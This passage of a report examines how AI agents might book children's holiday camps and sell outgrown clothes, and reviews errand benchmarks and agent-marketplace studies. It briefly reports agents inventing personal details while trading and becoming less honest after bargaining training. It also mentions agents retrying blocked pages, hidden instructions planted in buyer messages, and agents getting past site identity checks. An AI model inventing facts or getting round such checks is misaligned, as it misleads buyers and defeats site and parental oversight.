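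Priya's parents may be waiting to see what Maya's family does. The agent would have to get an answer from them before 31 March without pestering them or mentioning that Maya has had a lonely year at school. It couldn't just book for both girls, because under the City of Toronto's *How to Register for Recreation Programs*, people can register only their immediate family and those they are legally responsible for.

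### Fitting eight weeks together

Suppose two children each have six suitable camps to choose from in each of eight weeks. With the option of no camp, each child has seven choices a week, so there are 7 to the power 16, or about 33 trillion, possible schedules. A program that checked a million schedules per second would need more than a year to check them all.

Most of the constraints apply within a single week, so the program doesn't have to check every combination across all eight weeks. It can check whether Theo is old enough for a camp in the third week, and whether one parent can get both children to their camps by 9 a.m. that week, without considering the seventh. Each week has 7 × 7 = 49 combinations for the two children, which makes 392 over eight weeks, and the program can discard any that break a rule.

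The budget does link the weeks. At the daily rates in the City of Toronto's *2026 User Fees*, a five-day week costs 102.90 Canadian dollars at an ordinary CampTO camp and $247.55 at CampTO Plus. Sixteen ordinary weeks, eight for each child, would cost $1,646.40. A $2,000 budget would cover upgrading only two of them to CampTO Plus.

A solver can handle the budget with dynamic programming, working through the summer week by week. After each week, it keeps only the best plan for each possible total spent so far. If two plans both cost $700 by the end of the third week, the same options remain for each, so the solver can discard the worse one. If costs are rounded to whole dollars, there are 2,001 possible totals from $0 to $2,000. With 49 combinations a week for eight weeks, that makes at most about 784,000 calculations, which a phone could do in under a second.

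Other rules that link weeks add only a little bookkeeping. Toronto's Swim Ultra camp lasts two weeks, so the solver must also track whether each child is halfway through it, which at most quadruples the work. In Northern Ireland, Ards and North Down Borough Council's *Summer Schemes* cost £25 a week, but parents can book only one week per child because demand is high. The solver would have to track whether each child had already been booked for a week.

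To pick the best plan, though, the solver needs a score for each camp. Someone who knows Maya has to judge how much worse she would find magic camp without Priya than ball hockey with her.

### Deciding whether to hold a fallback

The best schedule may not be available when registration opens. Suppose a British family's first-choice camp for one week has a 60% chance of having a place. If the child doesn't get in, the week will cost the family £400 in lost pay and babysitting. Another camp will hold a place for a non-refundable £50 deposit.

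Without the fallback, the expected cost of an uncovered week is 0.4 × £400 = £160. With it, the family is certain to have cover and pays only the £50 deposit, an expected saving of £110. This assumes the camps charge about the same fees. At these prices, the deposit is worth paying unless the first choice has a better than 87.5% chance of offering a place, because 12.5% of £400 is £50.

Only the £50 is likely to be on a website. The agent has to estimate the 60% from how fast the camp filled last year or from the length of the waiting list. In Toronto, parents who join a waiting list online can see how many people are already on it, but can't check their place in it later. Booking for a child who needs extra support is more uncertain still, because parents must register before they can request the additional staff member.

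The £400 depends on things that only the family knows. If an aunt could come for the week for a £100 train fare, the expected cost falls to £40 and the deposit is no longer worth paying. She may have offered to do this at Christmas without the agent knowing.

A second child complicates the estimate because a parent has to stay at home if either child lacks a place. If each child has an independent 60% chance of a place, both get in only 36% of the time, and the expected cost rises to 0.64 × £400 = £256. If they always get in or miss out together, it stays at £160. Two £50 deposits are worth paying in either case, but the expected net saving is £156 in the first and only £60 in the second.

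Cancellation terms can make a fallback cheaper. According to the University of Cambridge's *Booking, Fees and Payments*, its summer playscheme issues a full credit for any booking cancelled before 12 July, so a parent who hears from the first-choice camp before then can cancel and lose nothing. Toronto charges $14.13 per child for each withdrawal and makes people who book two activities at the same time choose one, except when an activity overlaps with CampTO. The exception seems meant for something like a swimming lesson during a camp day, not a second camp, so Maya's family should probably hold any fallback with another organiser.

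### Seven o'clock on registration day

Toronto parents used to queue through the night for recreation programmes. blogTO's *Toronto parents frustrated by lack of space in recreation programs* (2019) describes two women waiting outside a community centre at −21°C. Most people now register online, and the rush lasts minutes. A commenter quoted in Now Toronto's *Toronto parents say kids’ program registration is still a complete headache* wrote, "It opens at 7. Everything good is gone by 7:02."

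The city lets parents save activities to a wish list beforehand. Tahnee Duncan, a Toronto mother, told Now Toronto that she logged in late for the spring programmes and still got three classes for her daughter because she had saved them to her list. Parents can't reorder the list, and each new item goes to the top, so they have to add the least wanted camp first and the most wanted last. If Priya's family changes its mind on 30 March, the agent may have to delete several items and add them again.

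On the day, the agent signs in early, refreshes the page at 7 a.m. and starts to enrol the children. If the site puts it in a queue, it must stop refreshing. This is a fixed procedure, provided the family has already decided what to do if Theo gets a place and Maya doesn't. Otherwise, the agent has to ask a parent to decide, and the parent is probably busy at that hour.

Payment is also a fixed step. The city lets families pay for any programme over $100 in two halves, one at registration and the other by the first day. An ordinary five-day week costs $102.90, so it just qualifies. Paying in halves would spread the cost, but it could give the family a second payment to remember for almost every week.

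### Identity checks and rules on automation

Toronto's booking site is a current example of how identity checks limit an agent. A parent opens an account with an email address and activates it through an emailed link. Even with a saved card, someone has to enter its three-digit security code at each payment. The city may also ask for a utility bill or similar document as proof of residence. It treats people who don't provide one as non-residents, who pay a surcharge and must wait ten days to register.

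An agent could get past all of these checks if the parent were willing to give it access to their email, card and household papers. The city's registration rules don't mention software agents. An agent that books for one family, through that family's account, doesn't seem to break the rule against registering for others, but a company whose agents book for thousands of families might.

Other organisations have rules that affect the use of agents more directly. The *Terms of Use* of Active Network, which runs registration websites, make users responsible for keeping their login details confidential. A parent who types a password into an agent's chat window may be breaking that rule. Logging in personally and then letting the agent take over is less likely to break it.

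The *Terms of Service* of Eventbrite, which sells event tickets, include a section headed "Scraping or Commercial Use of Site Content is Prohibited". Scraping means automatically copying data from web pages, and an agent that reads 50 listings into a table comes close to it. Eventbrite also requires a parent or legal guardian to register a child or buy the ticket. Depending on how the company applies these rules, an agent might have trouble even looking for activities there, and would need a parent to make the booking.

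Sites can enforce such rules by blocking clicks that come too fast or by setting puzzles meant to be hard for programs. An agent that meets such a puzzle should hand over to the parent, even if it could solve it. Organisers have good reason to want these limits at 7 a.m., because many agents competing for scarce places would push families without an agent further back in the queue.

### Speaking for a parent on a form

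Like permission slips, camp forms mix facts to copy with questions that take judgement, such as how a child behaves before an asthma attack. Requests for consent differ from both because, by agreeing, the parent gives the staff permission to do something or gives up a legal claim.

Under Toronto's waiver, the person registering accepts the risk of injury on behalf of the child and releases the city from all claims, except to the extent that negligent or intentional acts by the city or its staff caused the harm. That person also acknowledges having read and understood the waiver. If an agent ticks the box and no adult has read the text, the acknowledgement is false, though the waiver may still bind the parent.

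A parent who completes the *Authorization for administration of medicine*, a web form used by the City of Waterloo, another Ontario city, agrees to let staff give the child medicine. The form is only for children who take medication during the camp day, so an agent that completed every form on the site could authorise something the family never wanted. The city's *Summer camp parent consent form* has separate consents for excursions, publicity photos and snacks. A parent might agree to the excursions but refuse the photos, perhaps because of a custody dispute, and last year's answers would be a poor guide if the dispute is new.

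Organisers generally hold the adult responsible for what the form contains. In England, Sport in Herts' *Terms and Conditions for HAPpy Bookings* (2026) requires parents to make sure that their child is eligible and to give complete, accurate and current information, including medical conditions. For sports events, Active Network requires whoever registers to promise that they have full legal authority to sign for everyone they are registering, and to use the card. Software can't make such a promise for itself, so a parent who books through an agent is making it, possibly without knowing. It isn't clear how a court would treat consent that an agent gave without the parent seeing it.

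A cautious agent would fill in the facts, flag anything it's unsure about and leave the consents to an adult. This is awkward at 7 a.m., because the waivers appear between the cart and the payment page. But Toronto publishes its waiver in advance, so a parent can read it in March and only has to be there to tick the box.

Some of Toronto's paperwork requires an adult in any case. According to the City of Toronto's *For Parents and Caregivers*, someone must hand the participant form and any medication forms to staff in person before the child attends. Parents must sign a form for trips; verbal permission isn't enough. Staff release children only to the adults listed on the participant form and may ask for photo identification, so if the agent leaves the grandfather off that list, he could be turned away at 4 p.m. An earlier version of the form (City of Toronto, 2020) also required the parent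 to make sure that the emergency contact, such as a neighbour, saw a privacy notice.

### Keeping one plan straight until August

The plan keeps changing after registration day. Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 May, the city emails to say that Maya, who was on the waiting list, can have a place at circus camp in the sixth week. The family has 36 hours, until 6 a.m. on Sunday, to accept before staff can offer the place to the next child. Spotting the email and starting a countdown can follow a fixed rule. Deciding whether to accept is harder, because Maya wanted to go to circus camp in March and may no longer want to.

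Accepting also affects the rest of the plan. Maya has to withdraw from her current camp, which costs $14.13 and leaves Priya there without her. The circus camp may be too far across town from Theo's camp for one parent to reach both by 9 a.m. The new camp also requires its own forms, and the grandfather needs to know where to collect Maya.

A harness can keep the plan as a table, with a row for each child and week. The columns would show the camp, whether the place is booked or only wished for, what the family still owes, the last day to cancel and which forms are in. Every night an ordinary program could check those 16 rows for empty weeks, double bookings and approaching deadlines. This is much more reliable than having the model reread five months of messages.

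The table also needs to record the reasons for choices. If it omits that Maya is going to ball hockey because Priya is, an email about Priya's family being away that week changes nothing in the table, and every check still passes. As with the family's tastes in food, the agent must take care not to record a passing remark as a lasting preference. Tests on tasks that last for weeks are the best evidence of how long an agent can keep such a plan accurate.

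Cancelling needs care because it may be impossible to reverse. Once Maya gives up a place in a full camp, another child can take it. Getting a refund may also be a separate task. In England, parents who cancel through the booking site for Three Rivers District Council's *Playscheme* don't automatically receive a refund, so an agent that only cancelled the place might not get the family's money back.

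Six of the 12 steps are open-ended, five are fixed and one is specialist, using the same categories as for the meal errand. If a parent tells the agent in January which weeks need cover, and talks to the children and their friends' parents, the parent has already done three of the open-ended steps.

| Step | Kind | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that cover is needed | Open-ended | The first sign may be an email about something else |
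| Find camps | Specialist | Pulling dates, ages and prices out of differing websites |
| Check age and dates | Fixed | Comparing a birthday with the first day of camp |
| Ask the child | Open-ended | "I don't mind" has several meanings |
| Line up with friends | Open-ended | Another family's plans, and tact about one's own |
| Fit the weeks together | Fixed | A search in which most constraints are local |
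| Decide whether to hold a fallback | Open-ended | The chance of a place and the cost of a gap are estimates |
| Be ready when places open | Fixed | A known sequence of clicks, with second choices already agreed |
| Fill in medical and consent forms | Open-ended | Judging what staff need to know; an adult must give the consents |
| Pay | Fixed | A known amount by a known date |
| Watch the waiting list | Fixed | Spotting an email and counting 36 hours |
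| Answer offers and cancel what is no longer needed | Open-ended | The reasons for the original choice may have changed |

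## Selling outgrown clothes online

An agent that plans dinners or books camps deals mostly with people who want the errand to go well. But when it sells a coat, the buyer wants to pay less than the family hopes to get, and a few buyers don't intend to pay.

Suppose a British family's daughter has outgrown a winter coat labelled for ages six to seven. An agent could work out from her recent uniform orders that the coat no longer fits. It's harder to know whether the family wants to part with it. A younger cousin may need a coat in two winters, or the grandmother who bought it may ask about it at Christmas. Marketplaces leave this decision to the seller, and their tools start with a photo.

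### What the listing tools do

A person has to take that photo. For Vinted, the second-hand clothing site, Which? recommends natural daylight, a plain background and a square crop, because the site's square feed can cut off the bottom of a garment. An agent can check the photo against this advice and ask for another. It should also keep a copy of the original, since a seller who saves the result of eBay's background remover can't return to it, according to eBay's *Generative AI-enabled description and background*. The agent should also check whether the name tape in the collar shows the daughter's full name.

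The next job is to identify the coat. eBay's *‘Magical’ Listing Tool Harnesses the Power of AI* describes software, built with OpenAI's technology, that generates a title, description and category from one photo. Combined with eBay's other systems, it can also suggest a price and a postage cost. Depop (2024), a clothing marketplace, launched a tool that fills in the category, colour and brand from one photo and writes a description in the chatty style of the site's sellers, with hashtags. According to Which?, Vinted had nothing similar in December 2025.

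The tool from Avito, a Russian marketplace, goes further with clothes by also filling in material, size and condition, according to ComNews' *"Авито" научил ИИ создавать объявления по фотографии* (2026). Avito gave its own larger model some extra training on the kind of photos families take, with clothes on the sofa or the floor under household lighting. In early testing, people published more than 100,000 listings with the tool, about half of them without changing any fields, which could mean that the tool got those listings right or that many sellers didn't check.

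Published accuracy figures suggest that sellers should check the details a model fills in from a photo. In *Fashion Florence*, Berlia (2026) trained a small model on 3,688 labelled examples and tested it on 461 other photos. It picked the correct clothing category from six broad options 94.6% of the time, compared with 89.3% for GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model. It identified the material correctly only 63.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for GPT-4o mini. Newer general-purpose models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, but wool and acrylic can look the same in a photo, so the reliable way to identify the material is to read the care label.

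Small errors can block a sale. Morton (2026), in *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints*, describes a British seller who couldn't finish listing an item of girls' clothing because eBay's AI tool had put it under baby and toddler sizes, and the right size was no longer on the menu. Her family got round the problem by taking a picture of nothing, so the AI had nothing to work with, and then deleting it. Another seller reported spending about three times as long correcting the tool as listing items the old way.

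eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, told Fortune (2026) that US sellers who use the tool list 50% more items. Keen sellers may simply be more likely to use it, and the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

No tool can detect from a photo that a coat smells of dog or that its zip sticks. Writing an honest listing means deciding which of these facts a buyer would want to know, and the family may have stopped noticing some of them. A language model can also invent a plausible detail, such as that the coat is waterproof. Either way, the seller is responsible for the listing. Vestiaire Collective, a marketplace for designer clothes, tells sellers that they remain responsible for every field its AI fills in, and its staff may reject an item with wrong details.

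### The lowest price worth taking

Suppose one offer for the coat arrives each week, and every amount between £10 and £50 is equally likely. Waiting costs the family £1 a week in hall space and attention, and buyers they refuse don't come back. The best minimum price, r, is the one at which the expected gain from waiting for one more offer equals the £1 cost.

The next offer will be above r with probability (50 − r)/40. When it is, it will exceed r by (50 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from waiting a week, so the best r solves

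(50 − r)²/80 = 1

This gives 50 − r = √80, or about 8.94, so r is about £41. An offer of at least r arrives in 22% of weeks, so the sale takes about four and a half weeks on average. The average selling price is £45.53. After £4.47 of waiting costs, the family is left with £41.06, the same as r. Taking the first offer would leave them with £29 on average.

The best minimum price depends heavily on the cost of waiting. If the family is about to move house and each week costs £5, the minimum drops to £30, and the sale takes two weeks. With a deadline, the minimum falls each week. If only four more offers will come before spring, after which nobody wants a winter coat, the family should hold out for about £36 in the first week, £34 in the second and £29 in the third, then accept any offer in the fourth. Software can do all of these calculations by a fixed procedure.

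There is no fixed procedure for estimating the range of offers for this coat. Suppose the family expects offers of up to £50, but the best would be £44. If they still held out for £41, they would wait eleven and a half weeks on average and end up with about £31 after subtracting the cost of waiting. A minimum of £36 would have left them with almost £5 more. If nobody would pay over £40, the coat would never sell at the £41 minimum.

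Marketplaces' price suggestions may well rely too much on asking prices. Avito's are described as comparing the item with similar ones currently on offer, and those that Meta (2026) introduced on Facebook Marketplace are described as using similar items listed nearby. Some of the coats still listed are there because nobody bought them at those prices, so completed sales would be a better guide. A system trained on enough sales could probably give a decent price range for a common brand, so pricing is a specialist task, though a coat that a neighbour sewed would need more judgement.

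Language models have their own weaknesses in setting prices. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), an auction-based test, found that some agents bid at cost, with no profit, and some gave up. Agents were also slow to revise their bids after buyers' preferences shifted, which could matter for a winter coat still unsold in March.

The same formula helps to choose a marketplace. Suppose a second site attracts offers between £20 and £60 but takes a 20% fee from the seller. After the fee, the offers are worth £16 to £48, and the best minimum is £40. The second site is therefore worth about £1 less than the first, although its buyers offer £10 more. An agent must also check that a site allows AI agents. Morton's *eBay Encourages Buyers & Sellers To Use AI For The Holidays* reports that eBay has restricted them.

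### Questions from strangers

Many buyers ask for information that is already in the listing. In August 2025, eBay launched an assistant that drafts replies about an item's details or postage, using only the listing and the order. The seller can edit or dismiss a draft, and nothing is sent automatically. Facebook Marketplace's assistant can send replies automatically, for example about whether the item is still available and where to collect it.

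The remaining questions from buyers are harder to answer. Answering "Would it fit a tall five-year-old?" requires a sleeve measurement and perhaps a memory of how the coat fit the daughter at that age. The answer to "Is it from a smoke-free home?" may not be in the family's files. If it isn't, the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know and ask a parent, even though "yes" would please the buyer.

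eBay's assistant also keeps away from one subject altogether. It avoids questions about pricing or offers, so the seller has to do the bargaining. Another eBay feature lets the two sides make, counter and accept offers without leaving their messages, but someone still has to choose the numbers.

### What bargaining takes

Suppose a buyer writes, "Would you take £30? I can collect today." The family's minimum is £41, so the agent shouldn't accept, but the message also suggests that the buyer lives nearby and is in a hurry. She may have seen a similar coat for £32, or she may always open with a low offer. If she has noticed that the coat has been on the site for five weeks, she may expect the family to be getting impatient. A reply that mentions the house move on Saturday would confirm that they are.

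Arithmetic helps up to a point. Suppose the buyer raises her offer to £43. The agent could accept, or ask for £46 and risk losing her. If she leaves, the family goes back to waiting, which is worth about £41. Asking for £46 is worthwhile only if the chance that she'll agree is above 40%, because the family would gain £3 if she agrees and lose £2 if she leaves. The agent has to judge that chance from how she writes, how quickly she replies and what else she could buy.

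Good bargainers also look for things that matter more to one side than the other. The family may have a pair of wellingtons that it values at £3 but that would save the buyer £8. Adding them to the deal for £6 leaves the family £3 better off and the buyer £2 better off. To think of this offer, the agent needs to guess that a parent buying a winter coat might need boots too.

### Agents that traded for real people

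Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. The employees honored the deals from one version of the market, bringing in and exchanging the goods from 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

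Four markets ran at the same time, and the participants didn't know which was real. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare the results different models got for the same people and objects.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a wider analysis that accounted for who was buying, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average item cost about $20, so these differences are about 12% to 18% of the price. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to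 the same buyer for $65. Opus's items were also somewhat more likely to sell, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The people represented mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily be chance. The group was too small to rule out that people noticed a little. Still, it is hard to compare a lamp, two books and a sold bike with a different bundle, and a real seller would see only one result.

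Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with other research, in which instructions did matter.

In the Project Deal test, the buyers and sellers were colleagues who had volunteered, their employer had given them the money, and nobody was trying to cheat. Even so, one agent invented a recent house move and a conversation-starting chair while arranging a day out with someone's dog. If an agent made up a detail like that when a stranger asked about a coat, the seller would be making a false statement.

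### Simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulated a larger market with no human participants. Each simulated customer had an agent and a request for one to three dishes or services, with one or two other requirements such as outdoor seating. Other agents represented the businesses. The larger version of the simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase that met every requirement was worth about twice the usual price to the customer, and one that missed any of them was worth nothing.

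When the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast response had a 10 to 30 times advantage over a good one. If shoppers' agents still behave like this, a family's agent could sell a coat mainly by answering first, and a parent who replies after the children are in bed would lose sales to it. The models are old, though, and newer ones may wait for a second offer. The customers were also simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real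 ones would notice a poor choice.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examined why agents bargain badly. Pairs of agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had randomly drawn priorities, and in some runs one side also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The experiment ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement, using the model Qwen3 and, as a check, DeepSeek-R1.

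The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the lists well, but informed sellers still did worse than uninformed ones, by 0.044 on a scale from 0 (the point of walking away) to 1 (a perfect deal). Their buyers did 0.069 better. The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. In the coat example, such a seller would guess that the buyer needs boots and include the wellingtons for free.

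Requiring the agents to name a concession and a request before every offer didn't fix this. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. This makes the asking price in a family's listing important, and suggests that an agent shouldn't treat a buyer's "would you take £30?" as the starting point for bargaining.

It is less certain that stronger models always bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the possible gain in supply-chain deals and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining score. Size is only a rough guide to capability, so the two findings may be compatible. Together with Project Deal, these findings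 make it likely that a capable model helps, but they don't show that the next model will help more.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained to get better deals became less honest. Skill at persuading strangers is also a hazard well outside second-hand clothing sales. When the experimenters trained buyers and sellers together, the sellers came out ahead, but the two sides gained less in total than before the training.

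A family can avoid most of this by refusing offers. If the weekly offers in the pricing example are the most that each visitor would pay, the best fixed price is about £43.70. At that price, the coat takes just over six weeks to sell and leaves the family with about £37 after waiting costs. Even an agent that got every buyer to pay their maximum would leave the family with £41, which is less than £4 more.

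### Fraud, parcels and disputes

Simple rules stop many frauds. An agent can refuse to move the conversation to another app, ignore links for entering card details to "release" a payment, and ship nothing until the marketplace confirms that the buyer has paid. A message may also contain hidden instructions meant for the agent.

Some frauds get past such rules because every step looks normal. In August 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Oszukują na Vinted z pomocą AI. Platforma radzi, co powinni zrobić sprzedający* covered AI-assisted fraud on Vinted and the platform's advice to sellers. Kirkilaitė's Lithuanian report, *Įspėja apie naują sukčiavimo riziką „Vinted“ platformoje*, warned about AI-generated photos on the site. A buyer could receive an undamaged coat, generate a picture of it with a torn sleeve and ask for a refund.

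Sellers also cheat with fake photos. Science Feedback's *What you see is (not) what you get* found a service that offers to turn product photos into pictures of someone wearing the clothes. This gives honest families a reason to use plain photos of the actual coat, including its creases, since a flawless picture may now put buyers off. Vinted introduced new rules on counterfeits in the US, the UK and Australia on 8 October 2026 (Morton, 2026, *Vinted US, UK & Australia Terms Update Renames Buyer Protection Fee*). eBay has authenticated more than 15 million items, but a marketplace is unlikely to inspect an ordinary child's coat.

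An agent that is too suspicious of buyers loses sales. Suppose 2% of the people who message a seller are dishonest, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 19 cheats and 49 genuine buyers. Blocking everyone flagged would mostly turn away honest people, so the agent needs a way to find out more, such as asking a question that a genuine buyer could easily answer.

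Posting the coat is simple by comparison, apart from the walk to the post office. Facebook Marketplace can produce a prepaid label in a few clicks. The choice of label can matter later. Under a change eBay announced for October 2025, eBay repays the seller if a parcel arrives after the buyer has been refunded for non-delivery, provided the seller posted it on time, with tracking and an eBay label. An agent that used another carrier to save 40p would lose that protection, but a fixed rule can prevent the mistake.

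A dispute is harder. Suppose the buyer reports a stain on the coat's lining and asks for £15 back. The agent can check its original photos, but they may not show the lining. The buyer may be right, mistaken or lying, and the parent may remember a spilled hot chocolate. The family might think it worth refunding the £15 to avoid an evening of messages, or they might prefer to take the coat back and resell it. There seems to be no published test of how well agents settle such disputes.

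### The three errands compared

| Step | Kind | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to part with | Open-ended | Sentiment, cousins and future winters |
| Photograph it | Specialist | Judging light, focus and framing; a person holds the camera |
| Identify brand, size and flaws | Specialist | Recognising clothes and reading labels |
| Choose a marketplace | Fixed | Comparing fees, likely proceeds and rules on agents |
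| Set a price | Specialist | Estimating offers from past sales; the rest is a formula |
| Write an honest listing | Open-ended | Some of what a buyer needs to know isn't in the photo |
| Answer questions | Open-ended | A stranger can ask anything |
| Bargain | Open-ended | Depends on what the buyer knows and wants |
| Spot fraud | Open-ended | Dishonest buyers change their methods |
| Post the parcel | Fixed | A label, a deadline and a tracking number |
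| Settle disputes | Open-ended | Conflicting accounts, and a family's view of what is worth arguing about |

Half of the steps in the three errands are open-ended:

| Errand | Open-ended | Specialist | Fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week of meals | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Holiday camps | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Outgrown clothes | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| All three | 16 | 5 | 11 | 32 |

These totals depend on how each errand is divided into steps. For example, counting questions and bargaining as one conversation would lower the total for the clothes errand by one. Small differences between errands therefore mean little, but it would take a lot of regrouping to remove the open-ended steps from any errand.

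Selling clothes has three specialist steps, the most of any errand in this report, and marketplaces already sell or give away tools for all of them. Its open-ended steps are also the hardest for a parent to do in advance. With other errands, a parent can say in January which weeks need childcare, or on Sunday who won't eat fish. But four of the six open-ended steps in selling a coat begin only when a stranger writes, pays or complains. If the agent hands all of those back, the parent gets a well-written listing but still has to deal with the buyers.

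## How well agents do errands, and where they fail

Several research groups published tests of everyday errands in 2026. The best agents scored from about a third to about two thirds, but the tests count success differently. A task may count as failed because the agent picked a closed restaurant, or because it picked the right one but left a file name out of its note.

### A hundred everyday requests

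Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *ShellBench* on more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants. Software grouped the requests by meaning, and a model wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers used these scenarios to build 100 tasks, each with its own emails, calendar exports, receipts and chat logs. The median task has 188 files, some out of date and many irrelevant.

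In November 2026, the team ran 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 attempts in total. A typical task has seven or eight criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest pass rate, at 18.8%. Average pass rates differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% for Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers, to 45.2% for OpenClaw.

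The skill therefore seems to come mostly from the model. Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.4%. Particular pairings and chance account for the rest. The gap is partly due to some very weak models, and among the five best models, the choice of model accounts for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%. A bad pairing can also lower a model's score. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63% to 65% of its attempts in four of the harnesses but only 53% in Claude Code.

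All five harnesses are general-purpose and give the model files, a terminal and other tools. None keeps a record like a family's table of camp bookings. A harness designed for one errand might make more difference than these did.

More reasoning mainly helped the weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 48.9% at its highest, while the top three models gained only three or four points.

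The test has some weaknesses. Several of its authors maintain OpenClaw, the top-scoring harness, although it led the next one by only a hundredth of a point. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks and was also one of the models tested. Its grades on individual criteria matched those of human graders 89.9% of the time. When it graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly, it passed six of them on some runs and failed them on others. The agents also worked with files and simulated apps, so they never had to get through a real shop's checkout.

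### One dinner for four

One *ShellBench* task shows how much depends on the grading. A user named Zainab wants a single recommendation for dinner with three friends tonight. She asks the agent, which has 180 files to work with, for a short note that rules out the near-misses and cites the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing.

Most of the conditions are in the group chat. Priya is allergic to shellfish, including shrimp paste. Nathan can't have sesame and wants to keep to their usual spending, about £35 to £38 a head according to past receipts. Zainab leaves work in Shoreditch at 6:20 p.m. and has to be back online by 8:45.

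| Restaurant | Why it looks suitable | What the other files show |
|---|---|---|
| Marlowe Bistro | A saved web page lists it as open until 10 p.m. | That afternoon's email says it is closed for a private event |
| Baan Thai, Bloomsbury | It is fairly central | The curry paste contains shrimp and the dressing contains sesame oil |
| Baan Thai, Battersea | It has a table at 7:15 | The journey is too long |
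| Cicoria | It costs £38 a head | Service of 13.5% brings that to about £43 |
| Kesar Kitchen, Clerkenwell | Zainab has a table for four at 7:15 | The booking notes both allergies, and a £20 voucher keeps the cost down |

The agent also has to ignore a suspicious email about a voucher and keep a private family message out of the note.

Of 531 attempts, 522 chose Kesar Kitchen, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only the criterion on naming source files, which required citing the chat, Zainab's calendar, the receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The passes and these near misses make up 91% of attempts.

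That criterion was fair, because Zainab had asked for the files, and anyone checking an agent's work needs to know where it looked. But she and her friends would have had the same dinner without the file names. The harness mattered here too, since GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because of file names in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

Koc and colleagues also rescored the whole test without the criteria on naming sources. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 31.9%. Strict grading had understated what the models could do, but even the best one failed about three attempts in ten without those criteria.

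Some of the remaining failures would matter a great deal to a parent. One task required a plan that made sure somebody collected a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m., and 422 of 531 attempts failed this criterion. An answer that didn't mention the pickup failed automatically. Koc and colleagues class this as a safety criterion and acknowledge that it partly measures completeness. It is reasonable to count it as both, because a plan that omits the pickup could leave a child waiting at school.

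### Real websites and the last click

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 real websites, such as buying things, making reservations and filling in applications. The agents loaded pages, signed in and completed forms as a customer would. Software intercepted the final submission before it reached the site, so the agents placed no real orders.

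Eight models took this test in spring 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 33.3%, and all eight failed the same 68 tasks. Many sites blocked the agents as suspected bots, which counted as a failure even when the agent had made no mistake. The scores therefore depend on how sites treat agents as well as on the agents' skill.

Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and stopped there. For many families this would be a minor nuisance, and Google's CC is designed to leave submitting and paying to a person. But a child could miss out on a place if it happened on the morning camp registration opens.

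Many agents kept working on tasks they were going to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. Some of the extra calls were repeated attempts to get past the same blocked page.

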